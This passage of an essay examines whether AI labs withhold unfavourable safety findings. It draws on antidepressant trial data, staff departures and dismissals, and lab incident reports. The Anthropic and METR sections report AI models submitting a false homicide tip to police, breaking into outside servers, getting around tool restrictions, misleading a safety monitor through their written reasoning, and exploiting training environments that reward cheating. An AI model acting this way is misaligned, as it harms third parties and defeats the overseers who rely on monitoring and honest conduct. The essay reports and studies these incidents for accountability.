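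Releases like this could make paper counts almost meaningless. Strauss and colleagues credited OpenAI with 64 generative AI papers in just over five years. If 16 of those (25%) concerned safety, adding the 722 manuscripts to the total would cut safety's share to 2%, even though OpenAI would have published the same amount of safety research and hardly any more about its training methods.

The manuscripts advertise the lab to its competitors' staff without identifying the people who made the model capable of such proofs. Competitors therefore can't learn from them whom to hire, as they could from a paper on a new training method.

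The table separates results from methods for both kinds of research.

| | What the lab found | How the lab did it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Usually in system cards, often with too little detail to repeat the tests | Often in papers, though probably less so for defences against attack |
| Capabilities | Widely advertised through test scores, products and proofs | Mostly private for the leading labs' largest models |

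Labs seem to publish their methods more fully for safety research than for capabilities research. An outsider can read how Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal, but not how it trained the model it sells. Both the recruitment view and the view that labs decide what to publish based on danger predict this difference, since sharing a safety method loses a lab few sales and may prevent accidents. The difference is harder to reconcile with a strong version of the argument that labs hide their talent, because labs still publish safety papers with researchers' names on them.

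Researchers outside safety can still publish. Strauss and colleagues counted more than five other papers for every safety paper from the five companies. Much of that other work came from Google and Microsoft, and it includes applications and studies of small models that competitors could not use to catch up. A lab can therefore offer many of its capabilities researchers a publication record, as long as they don't write about how it builds its best models.

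## Are unfavourable safety findings held back?

A lab could publish most of its safety methods and still hold back the findings that make it look bad, and outsiders can't tell how many papers were withheld. Medical researchers had the same problem with drug trials, and partly solved it by using a list of trials that included those companies never published.

### Antidepressant trials in the regulator's files

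In 2008 the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared what drug companies had told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. A company has to register a trial with the FDA in advance if it wants to use the results to get a drug approved, so the agency's files include the trials that went badly. Turner's team found 74 trials of 12 drugs in these files. They then searched literature databases and contacted the companies to find the matching publications, according to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*. The table uses the counts in *Reporting bias in medical research*, a later review.

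| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Never published | Published as favourable | Published as unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 38 | 1 | 37 | 0 |
| Unfavourable or questionable | 36 | 22 | 11 | 3 |
| All | 74 | 23 | 48 | 3 |

Of the 74 trials, 51 were published, and 48 of those (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that only 38 of the 74 (51%) did. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did.

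The FDA's files revealed unpublished trials and what each company had originally planned to measure. Suppose a company plans to judge its drug by patients' depression scores, finds no effect, and then writes a paper about how much better the patients slept. Readers would think the trial had succeeded. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 trials, found ten unfavourable trials that looked favourable in print because the papers omitted bad outcomes or swapped the main measure for a secondary one.

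Nobody could have worked this out from the journals alone. Researchers often look for missing studies by checking whether small published trials report larger benefits than big ones, which can happen when disappointing small trials go unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias* found no visible sign of this pattern for any of the 12 drugs, even bupropion, for which two-thirds of the trials had unpublished results.

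Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that companies still published trials of newer drugs selectively, but less than they had for older ones. Leading medical journals had by then begun to refuse trials that weren't registered beforehand, which may be part of the reason.

AI labs don't tell any outside body when they start an experiment, so there is no outside list of experiments to compare with what they publish. A safety team may also run dozens of small tests in a week and drop many of them for good reasons. The known cases mostly come from unhappy staff or from the labs themselves. They can't show what share of bad news labs withhold, but they can suggest why a lab withheld or released a particular finding.

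### Google's review of sensitive topics

Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) reported that Google had added a stage to its publication review that year. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they worked on topics such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or politics. Eight current and former employees told the reporters, Dave and Dastin, that Google already checked papers for trade secrets. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told researchers who had written a study on content recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this didn't mean hiding "from the real challenges".

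Google declined to comment to Reuters. It had told research staff on an internal page that seemingly inoffensive projects increasingly raised "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* noted that Google was already facing criticism over the departure earlier that month of Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of its Ethical AI team. Gebru had written a paper with colleagues at Google and the University of Washington about the risks of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they absorb from their training text. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation and set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while she said it had fired her.

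Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper did not meet the company's standard because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that the authors had given reviewers one day's notice instead of the required two weeks. A journal referee might well have made the same criticism of the content, but would more often have asked for the missing references than for the paper's withdrawal. Referees at an academic conference accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 as *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. Google could not have kept it secret, because some of the paper's authors worked elsewhere.

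Hiring can't explain Google's behaviour, because Gebru's presence had made the company more credible to researchers it might want to recruit, and the dispute damaged that credibility. Security doesn't explain it either, since the paper gave attackers nothing to use. The wording of Google's policy suggests the company was concerned about reputation and regulation. The requests for a more positive tone also resemble the antidepressant trials that were made to look favourable when published, because readers got a paper but couldn't see what its authors had softened.

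### OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which relies on a WIRED investigation, reports that he had become frustrated with limits on what the team could publish. In a farewell message, he described a tension between serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other team member left. DigiconAsia's *Economist's real reason for resignation from big tech AI firm revealed* (2025) reports that OpenAI had scaled back studies of which jobs are vulnerable to AI.

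Shortly after Cunningham left, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*. He argued that OpenAI puts AI into the world and so, unlike a research institute, has to take responsibility for the results. The company told WIRED that it had widened its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

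OpenAI may have both expanded its economic research and become more selective about which findings to release. Its economists published some work, including a study of how people use ChatGPT that Cunningham co-authored, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham*. METR, the non-profit he later joined, tests what AI models can do. Outsiders can read Gebru's paper and judge whether Google's objections were fair, but they can't read and judge any economic research that OpenAI didn't release.

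If the accounts are right, politics is the most likely explanation for OpenAI's limits on publishing. A forecast that AI will replace many workers advertises the technology to employers, so a company that wanted only publicity for its models would have released it. But the same forecast gives voters and officials a reason to restrict AI. Competition for researchers should have pushed OpenAI towards publishing, and at least two economists apparently left because of the limits.

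### Figures on use but not on harm

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and campaign groups, looked at what the public can learn about AI models after their release. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* covers 13 organisations and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. People outside the companies now have more information than ever about how others use AI and how it might affect jobs, but they still don't know how common harms and serious incidents are.

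A company may publish no figure on harm because it has never counted cases, rather than because it is hiding the number. Harm is harder to count than use, since a company can sort conversations by subject but can't see whether a person who asked about poisons went on to hurt anyone. Companies can also reply that they share some security incidents privately, and Partnership on AI agrees that this can help others detect threats sooner.

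But Partnership on AI also found that companies hosting their own models can track how and why people use them without compromising privacy. The same records could show how often people ask for help with fraud, or how often a model gives dangerous advice. If a company analyses its records to study usage but not these risks, the lack of evidence about them is at least partly its choice.

The prevalence of most misuse remains unknown. The main exception is sexual images of children that users upload or generate. Companies report these, apparently because American law requires online services to report such images to a national clearing house when they find them. No similar duty applies to most other misuse.

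Outsiders who uncover a problem can also prompt a company to publish figures on it. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued OpenAI. Two months later the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. It released the estimate along with test results showing that an updated model handled such conversations better.

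### Failed methods and faulty products

Labs readily publish some disappointing results. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists a Google DeepMind report of negative results for sparse autoencoders, which are tools that break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on these tools, and said in the same report that it was making them a lower priority. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and six colleagues explained that the team had largely given up trying to reverse-engineer models completely.

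OpenAI has done the same. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents in which AI systems behave well or badly, to see whether it would pick up the behaviour. Training on the bad examples made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning. The choice of documents made little difference on more realistic tests. OpenAI published these "early negative results" hoping others would study the question.

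These papers show that labs publish failures as well as successes. However, a lab loses no customers by reporting that a research method failed, and the report spares other researchers from repeating the work. DeepMind published its negative results at about the time staff were alleging that it held back research unflattering to Gemini. A lab that is candid about its methods can still be guarded about its products, so publishing a finding that reflects badly on a product is a harder test of its openness.

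### Anthropic's reports on its own models

Anthropic has published several unfavourable safety findings about its own models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, released on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and got around restrictions on data and on their own tools. The company said that it wanted to be open about what its models do during testing and use, and that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

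In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms in general. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and told the police that it remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

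The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (the dates in Fortune's account put it at 81 days). Their complaint covers both detection and reporting, so it doesn't show how long Anthropic knew about the tip before contacting them.

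The police hadn't noticed the tip, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about it. Once Anthropic had told them, they could announce the incident themselves, so publishing a report two days later gave away little more. The question is therefore why Anthropic told the police. Principle is a better explanation than California's duty to report critical safety incidents, which is meant for far graver events. Anthropic may also have wanted good relations with the government, since it briefed the White House on the cases that involved public agencies. Its report left out the names of the organisations affected, partly at their request. The public learned the police's side because the department issued its own statement.

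Outside events played a larger part in Anthropic's earlier reports of models breaking into other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that a disclosure by OpenAI had prompted it to look for such cases. It searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and reported three incidents on 30 July. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another incident from its own tests.

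Anthropic's search had missed some transcripts, which the company found in August while gathering files for an independent investigation by METR. They included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In September it withdrew the part of its July account that described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing their attacks. Although Anthropic had volunteered its first account, that account was therefore incomplete and too favourable.

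The September report also includes figures that competitors could use to sell against Anthropic. When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. One of the company's monitoring systems would have missed the worst incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

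In August, Anthropic described problems with its training methods that outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering, whereas the organisations whose systems the models had entered could have discovered the attacks themselves. Anthropic had accidentally trained some models on their own written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real thinking. In April it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for faults such as rewarding cheating. Human reviewers had also wrongly dismissed some of the automatic warnings. The disclosure included a favourable claim too, that the company's work on these environments had probably prevented worse incidents.

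Anthropic may have made these disclosures on principle, or to impress safety researchers, who know how common such mistakes are and would value a lab that discusses them. It may also have hoped to persuade governments to slow AI development across the industry, which it supported in the same post. Legal requirements and discovery by outsiders don't explain these disclosures well.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", meaning that its effects don't carry over well to situations unlike those in training. Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is awkward for Anthropic to publish, because customers buy Claude partly for its character. But the paper gives no failure rate that a customer could compare with a rival's, so it probably loses the company few sales.

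Recruitment may explain this post better than it explains the police report. Lindsey explains what Anthropic's interpretability team is working on and why. He mentions a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and notes that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A researcher looking for important unsolved problems would learn from the post that Anthropic has them. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, adapted *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) for the public from a document he had written for colleagues. He thought current models were pretty well aligned but was very worried about future ones.

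### What a recruit can learn from an admission

A safety researcher choosing between labs wants to know whether she will be able to publish unfavourable findings. Any lab can promise this in an interview, but a published report on faults in a lab's own product shows that the lab does not suppress all such findings. It also shows that the lab looks for serious problems and has the models and records she would need to study them.

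Suppose she considers three policies equally likely: the lab publishes none of its unfavourable findings, publishes each with a one-in-five chance, or publishes them all. Suppose also that the lab makes ten such findings in a year, and that she then sees a striking admission.

| Lab's policy | Her estimate before | Chance of at least one admission | Her estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes none | 33% | 0% | 0% |
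| Publishes one in five | 33% | 89% | 47% |
| Publishes all | 33% | 100% | 53% |

The chance in the second row is 1 − 0.8¹⁰. She can now rule out that the lab hides everything, which makes it considerably more attractive to her. But she has learned almost nothing about whether it publishes all its bad findings or only a fifth of them. She couldn't tell from two or three admissions either, unless she knew whether the lab had made three findings or thirty. A lab that wanted to appeal to people like her could therefore publish a few memorable failures each year and keep the rest private.

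The antidepressant trials illustrate this. Three papers honestly reported unfavourable results, and someone defending the drug companies in 2008 could have cited them. Only the FDA's files revealed the 33 other unfavourable trials, which had either never been published or been published as successes.

AI labs do keep records that could partly serve the same purpose, since they store transcripts of what their models do. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to its transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to let employees share confidential information with METR. Anthropic also promised to set clear criteria for what it reports and when. If a lab published such criteria in advance and let an outside body search its transcripts, that body could count the incidents that met the criteria and check how many the lab had disclosed. Transcripts would not be enough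 to check the lab's research, because they record what a model did and not what the researchers concluded from it. Researchers would also have to register their most important safety experiments before they knew the results, for example in the private, time-stamped repository that *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* recommends, and an outside body would have to be able to read the entries.

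## Does researchers' power to quit change what labs release?

A lab's staff know about many findings that outsiders can't see. If they object when the lab hides one, and they would be hard to replace, the lab has more reason to disclose it. Resignations, protests and dismissals since 2024 give some idea of how much influence researchers have, though few of these disputes were about publishing.

### Exit and voice

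In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. A diner who dislikes a restaurant usually goes elsewhere, while a citizen who dislikes a law is more likely to protest. Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives them more reason to argue.

Workers with scarce skills should have more power both to leave (exit) and to press for change from inside (voice). They can leave easily because they can find another job quickly, and their employer has trouble replacing them. Managers who know this have a reason to listen to their complaints and to hesitate before punishing them. But Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. Nigeria's state railway kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. He thought this was partly because the customers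 who minded most switched to lorries instead of demanding better trains.

OpenAI's staff showed that a protest can be powerful when employees are ready to leave. After the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter demanding that the board reinstate him and resign. They threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, if it refused. He returned within five days. But almost all the employees agreed, and a planned share sale gave them a financial reason to want him back.

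A dispute over one paper would involve far fewer people. In the invented example of a best-selling model that hides its mistakes, publishing the finding cost the lab $9.5 million more than it gained. If researchers threaten to leave, the lab should still publish when

number of objectors × chance that each leaves × cost of losing each > $9.5 million

Suppose each objector has a 50% chance of leaving if the lab refuses to publish, and each departure would cost the lab $3 million. Three objectors add $4.5 million to the expected cost of refusing, which is less than the $9.5 million needed to change the lab's decision, so it keeps the finding secret. Seven add $10.5 million, so the lab publishes. Even a researcher who was certain to leave could change the decision alone only if losing her would cost the lab more than $9.5 million.

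### The departures of 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024, saying safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He soon joined Anthropic. In *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, Lazzaro (2024) noted that Leike's new job sounded almost identical to his old one and suggested that a lab's commitment to safety might become an important factor in hiring.

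OpenAI responded by saying it was willing to delay models that had not reached its safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). It also disbanded Leike's team and divided the work among other groups. Leike had complained that the company put too little of its effort into preparing for future models, but he did not accuse it of suppressing papers. His departure shows that a lab's priorities can lead a top safety researcher to leave for a rival, but it is not evidence that labs will publish more to keep such researchers.

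The same month, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo had left in April because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly. He had refused to sign, although the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Within days of the report, Altman said the clause embarrassed him. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from the agreement.

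This is the clearest case from 2024 in which people who left a lab changed what others could say about it. Besides the fear of losing staff, bad publicity and possible lawsuits probably mattered too. Former employees could now criticize OpenAI, but they still had to keep its secrets, so they could not publish an experiment it had decided to withhold.

Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of human-level AI. He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

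Miles Brundage's resignation that October was more directly about publishing. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted fewer limits on his topics and hoped that people would take his warnings more seriously once he no longer worked in the industry. He was on good enough terms with the company that Altman commented on a draft of his announcement. Brundage could continue his policy work without access to OpenAI's models, but a colleague who tested those models would have had to give up that research to write freely.

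### The resignations of autumn 2026

The next large wave of resignations came after OpenAI and Anthropic both announced over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and entered real computer systems. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned publicly after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and called on other staff to reconsider their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

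Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received any of its shares, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). This made it harder to dismiss his warning as an advertisement for the company, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. Several colleagues endorsed his concerns while staying at Anthropic. Hubinger replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", and said the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*.

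In Hirschman's terms, one person's exit had encouraged others to use their voice. But Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, did not ask Anthropic to publish more. He objected to the race between AI companies, and more papers would not have met that objection. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was genuine but inadequate under such pressure to compete. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared that it would.

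Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks earlier to join METR. In Benton (2026), *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, he said Coxon's resignation had prompted him to write about his decision sooner than planned. He argued that competition pushes every leading lab to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Josh Engels left Google for independent safety research around the same time, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026).

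A researcher who joins an evaluator may be able to publish findings about the labs that she could not have published as a lab employee. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI asked METR to investigate. According to the copy of METR's report in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to its conclusions beyond the redactions METR pointed out. METR could do this work only because OpenAI gave it access.

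David Robinson, who had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced his resignation in an Atlantic essay on 3 October. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that fixing problems after launch "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable. OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safeguards. Robinson was unusually well placed to know what the safety reports left out, but he complained that the company rushed from launch to launch, not that it had made him hide results.

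### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Its spokesperson told CBS News that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). All three had often posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks.

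The researchers published a joint letter on 8 October, and each gave a different account of why they had been dismissed. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

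*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three fired researchers also denied telling The Information, a technology news outlet, about concerns that OpenAI's new Astra model was hard to monitor. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access. They also warned of a "chilling" effect on colleagues, which *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) mentions in its headline summary.

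CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its rules. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what each person had done. A company can have good reasons not to publish details about former staff. But outsiders can't check either side's account, so the company can't expect them to take its word over that of its former staff.

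Even if OpenAI dismissed all three fairly, other employees may now be more careful about talking to evaluators. METR published its report in August, before the dismissals, so they could not have affected it. Any effect would show up in later investigations, if OpenAI's staff volunteer less information or the company lets evaluators see fewer records.

On the day the three published their letter, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose work helped create modern AI, also published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

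### Influence over donations and legislation

The best evidence that researchers can change a lab's decisions comes from politics. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of highly paid researchers who challenge their executives in public. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. Researchers and other employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards supporting some of it. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California.

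An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to take safety seriously and embrace regulation to keep the best researchers. A source close to the Trump administration complained that researchers had "neutered" the company. Both sources describe researchers as influential, but people who say this may have reasons to exaggerate. Employees may like to take credit for a policy change, and an official frustrated with OpenAI may find it convenient to blame the staff.

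OpenAI said its policy depends mainly on how fast its own technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies also told Curi that executives had adapted to political hostility towards AI and to attention to safety incidents, and that they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. These pressures coincided with the researchers' criticism, so their effects are hard to separate. The donation is more convincing evidence of the researchers' influence because they had objected to that particular group, but a public backlash against the industry would also have made the donation look unwise.

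A company can also give way more easily on a donation than on a damaging paper. Brockman saved $25 million by changing his mind, and he can still donate later. A lab that publishes a serious fault in its best-selling product loses sales and can't take the information back. Researchers can also criticise a donation openly once the press has reported it, but they may break their contracts by mentioning an unpublished result.

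The two bills might eventually affect what labs publish. If researchers persuade a lab to accept a transparency law, the law could require the lab to disclose information long after those researchers have left. It would also apply to rival labs whose own researchers had not protested. But backing a bill is different from releasing a finding, and the most useful evidence would be a case in which a lab released a finding because its researchers threatened to leave.

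### The search for a publication decision

No lab is publicly known to have changed what it releases specifically because its researchers could quit. The closest known case is at Google. In February 2021, two months after Gebru's departure, Reuters reported that Google would change how it reviewed scientists' papers to calm its research staff. Two engineers had recently resigned over her treatment. Managers told employees that they were testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and expected most papers not to need extra vetting.

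Protest and resignations probably influenced Google's procedure here, since the managers said they were trying to regain their researchers' trust. Google promised a clearer review process but did not release a particular paper that it had blocked. The episode also did not prevent the stricter rules that DeepMind's staff described in 2025, and there has been no report that DeepMind relaxed those rules when researchers left over them.

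OpenAI's alignment blog may be another case. Employees wanted an outlet for their safety research and seem to have got one without anyone resigning. But the blog also helps OpenAI recruit, and the company may never have wanted to keep such short, informal work secret.

The OpenAI economists' departures led to a memo defending the company's approach, not to the release of the findings they thought it had held back. Anthropic published its unusually frank disclosures about its training methods in August, before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't explain them. A general fear of losing safety researchers might have contributed, but Anthropic has not said so.

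Successful threats to quit would be hard to detect. Suppose researchers at a lab object to 20 decisions to block a paper. The lab gives way on 15, and two people resign over the other five. Outsiders would see 15 ordinary papers and two resignations, and might conclude that protest never works, though it worked in three-quarters of the cases. The lab would have no reason to reveal that its staff had forced it to publish, and the researchers would have no reason to embarrass managers who had agreed with them.

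The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that researchers' power to quit doesn't change what labs release. Labs keep drafts and reviewers' comments, which could show when a decision changed and who had objected. Without those records, former reviewers could still say how often a lab released a paper after its authors threatened to leave. It would also help to know whether researchers with offers from rival labs get more papers approved than colleagues who do similar work without one.

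### Shares and the fear of dismissal

Researchers who are hard to replace can still lose a lot by protesting, including any shares they have not yet received. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, but according to Axios, most of the other researchers who had resigned over safety, particularly from Google, left after years of work and had presumably received theirs. Someone who objects to the blocking of a paper in her second year may wait until her fourth to protest, by which time the finding may be out of date.

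A rival lab that badly wants a researcher can compensate her for the shares she forfeits by quitting, but a non-profit such as METR probably can't. The scarcity of researchers therefore makes it much easier to move to another lab than to leave the industry in protest. Curi reports that some top researchers have negotiated favourable schedules for receiving their shares, so the most influential researchers may lose the least by leaving.

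Researchers may also fear dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for allegedly leaking information, as Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on safety. He later said that OpenAI had rebuked him for sending its board a memo about weak security and had then looked for a reason to remove him. He also said that the document OpenAI accused him of leaking contained nothing confidential. The blogger thezvi summarised his account in *OpenAI #8*, warning that it was only one side of the story but noting that OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week.

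Two months after those dismissals, 13 current and former employees of AI labs signed a public letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked companies to let staff criticise them and not to retaliate against those who reveal risks after other channels have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The next month, US senators asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and its channels for whistleblowers, in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published.

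The dismissals of 2026 suggest that OpenAI was willing to lose some safety staff even when talented researchers were scarce. Curi describes the influence of an elite whose pay can reach hundreds of millions of dollars. A lab may find it much easier to replace a programme manager such as Wang, or a safety researcher, than someone who knows how to train its next model. If so, the people most likely to object when a lab hides a safety finding have less power than the general shortage of AI researchers would suggest.

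### Who stays behind

If safety-minded employees follow Bengio's advice one at a time, the labs may become more secretive. Suppose eight people at the invented lab object to hiding the finding about its best-selling model. Together they add $12 million to the expected cost of withholding it, so the lab publishes the finding. If two of them had already left over other disputes, and their replacements didn't mind secrecy, the remaining six would add only $9 million, and the lab would withhold the finding.

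A lab might even be glad to see its critics go. Hirschman observed that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their opponents to go into voluntary exile, where they caused less trouble. A lab that can hire quickly could replace people who argue about publication with people who don't, unless the critics are the researchers it most needs. In 2026, for example, DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left.

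Some signs suggest that departures have changed OpenAI's staff in this way. Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher, resigned in late 2024 and cited a shift in the company's culture since many important colleagues had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. Robinson wrote that his three and a half years had made him one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. But fast growth would also shorten the average tenure, even if few people resigned, and new recruits may care about openness as much as the people they replaced. No published survey compares them.

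People who leave can also still influence a lab from outside. Coxon's resignation encouraged colleagues to speak, and a threat to leave as a group would be stronger if employees had recently seen others leave and find good work elsewhere. At METR, Benton may learn more about several labs than he could have told the public about one lab as its employee. Whether he can publish what he learns will depend largely on the access that labs give METR. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed feared that the company would cut back this access.
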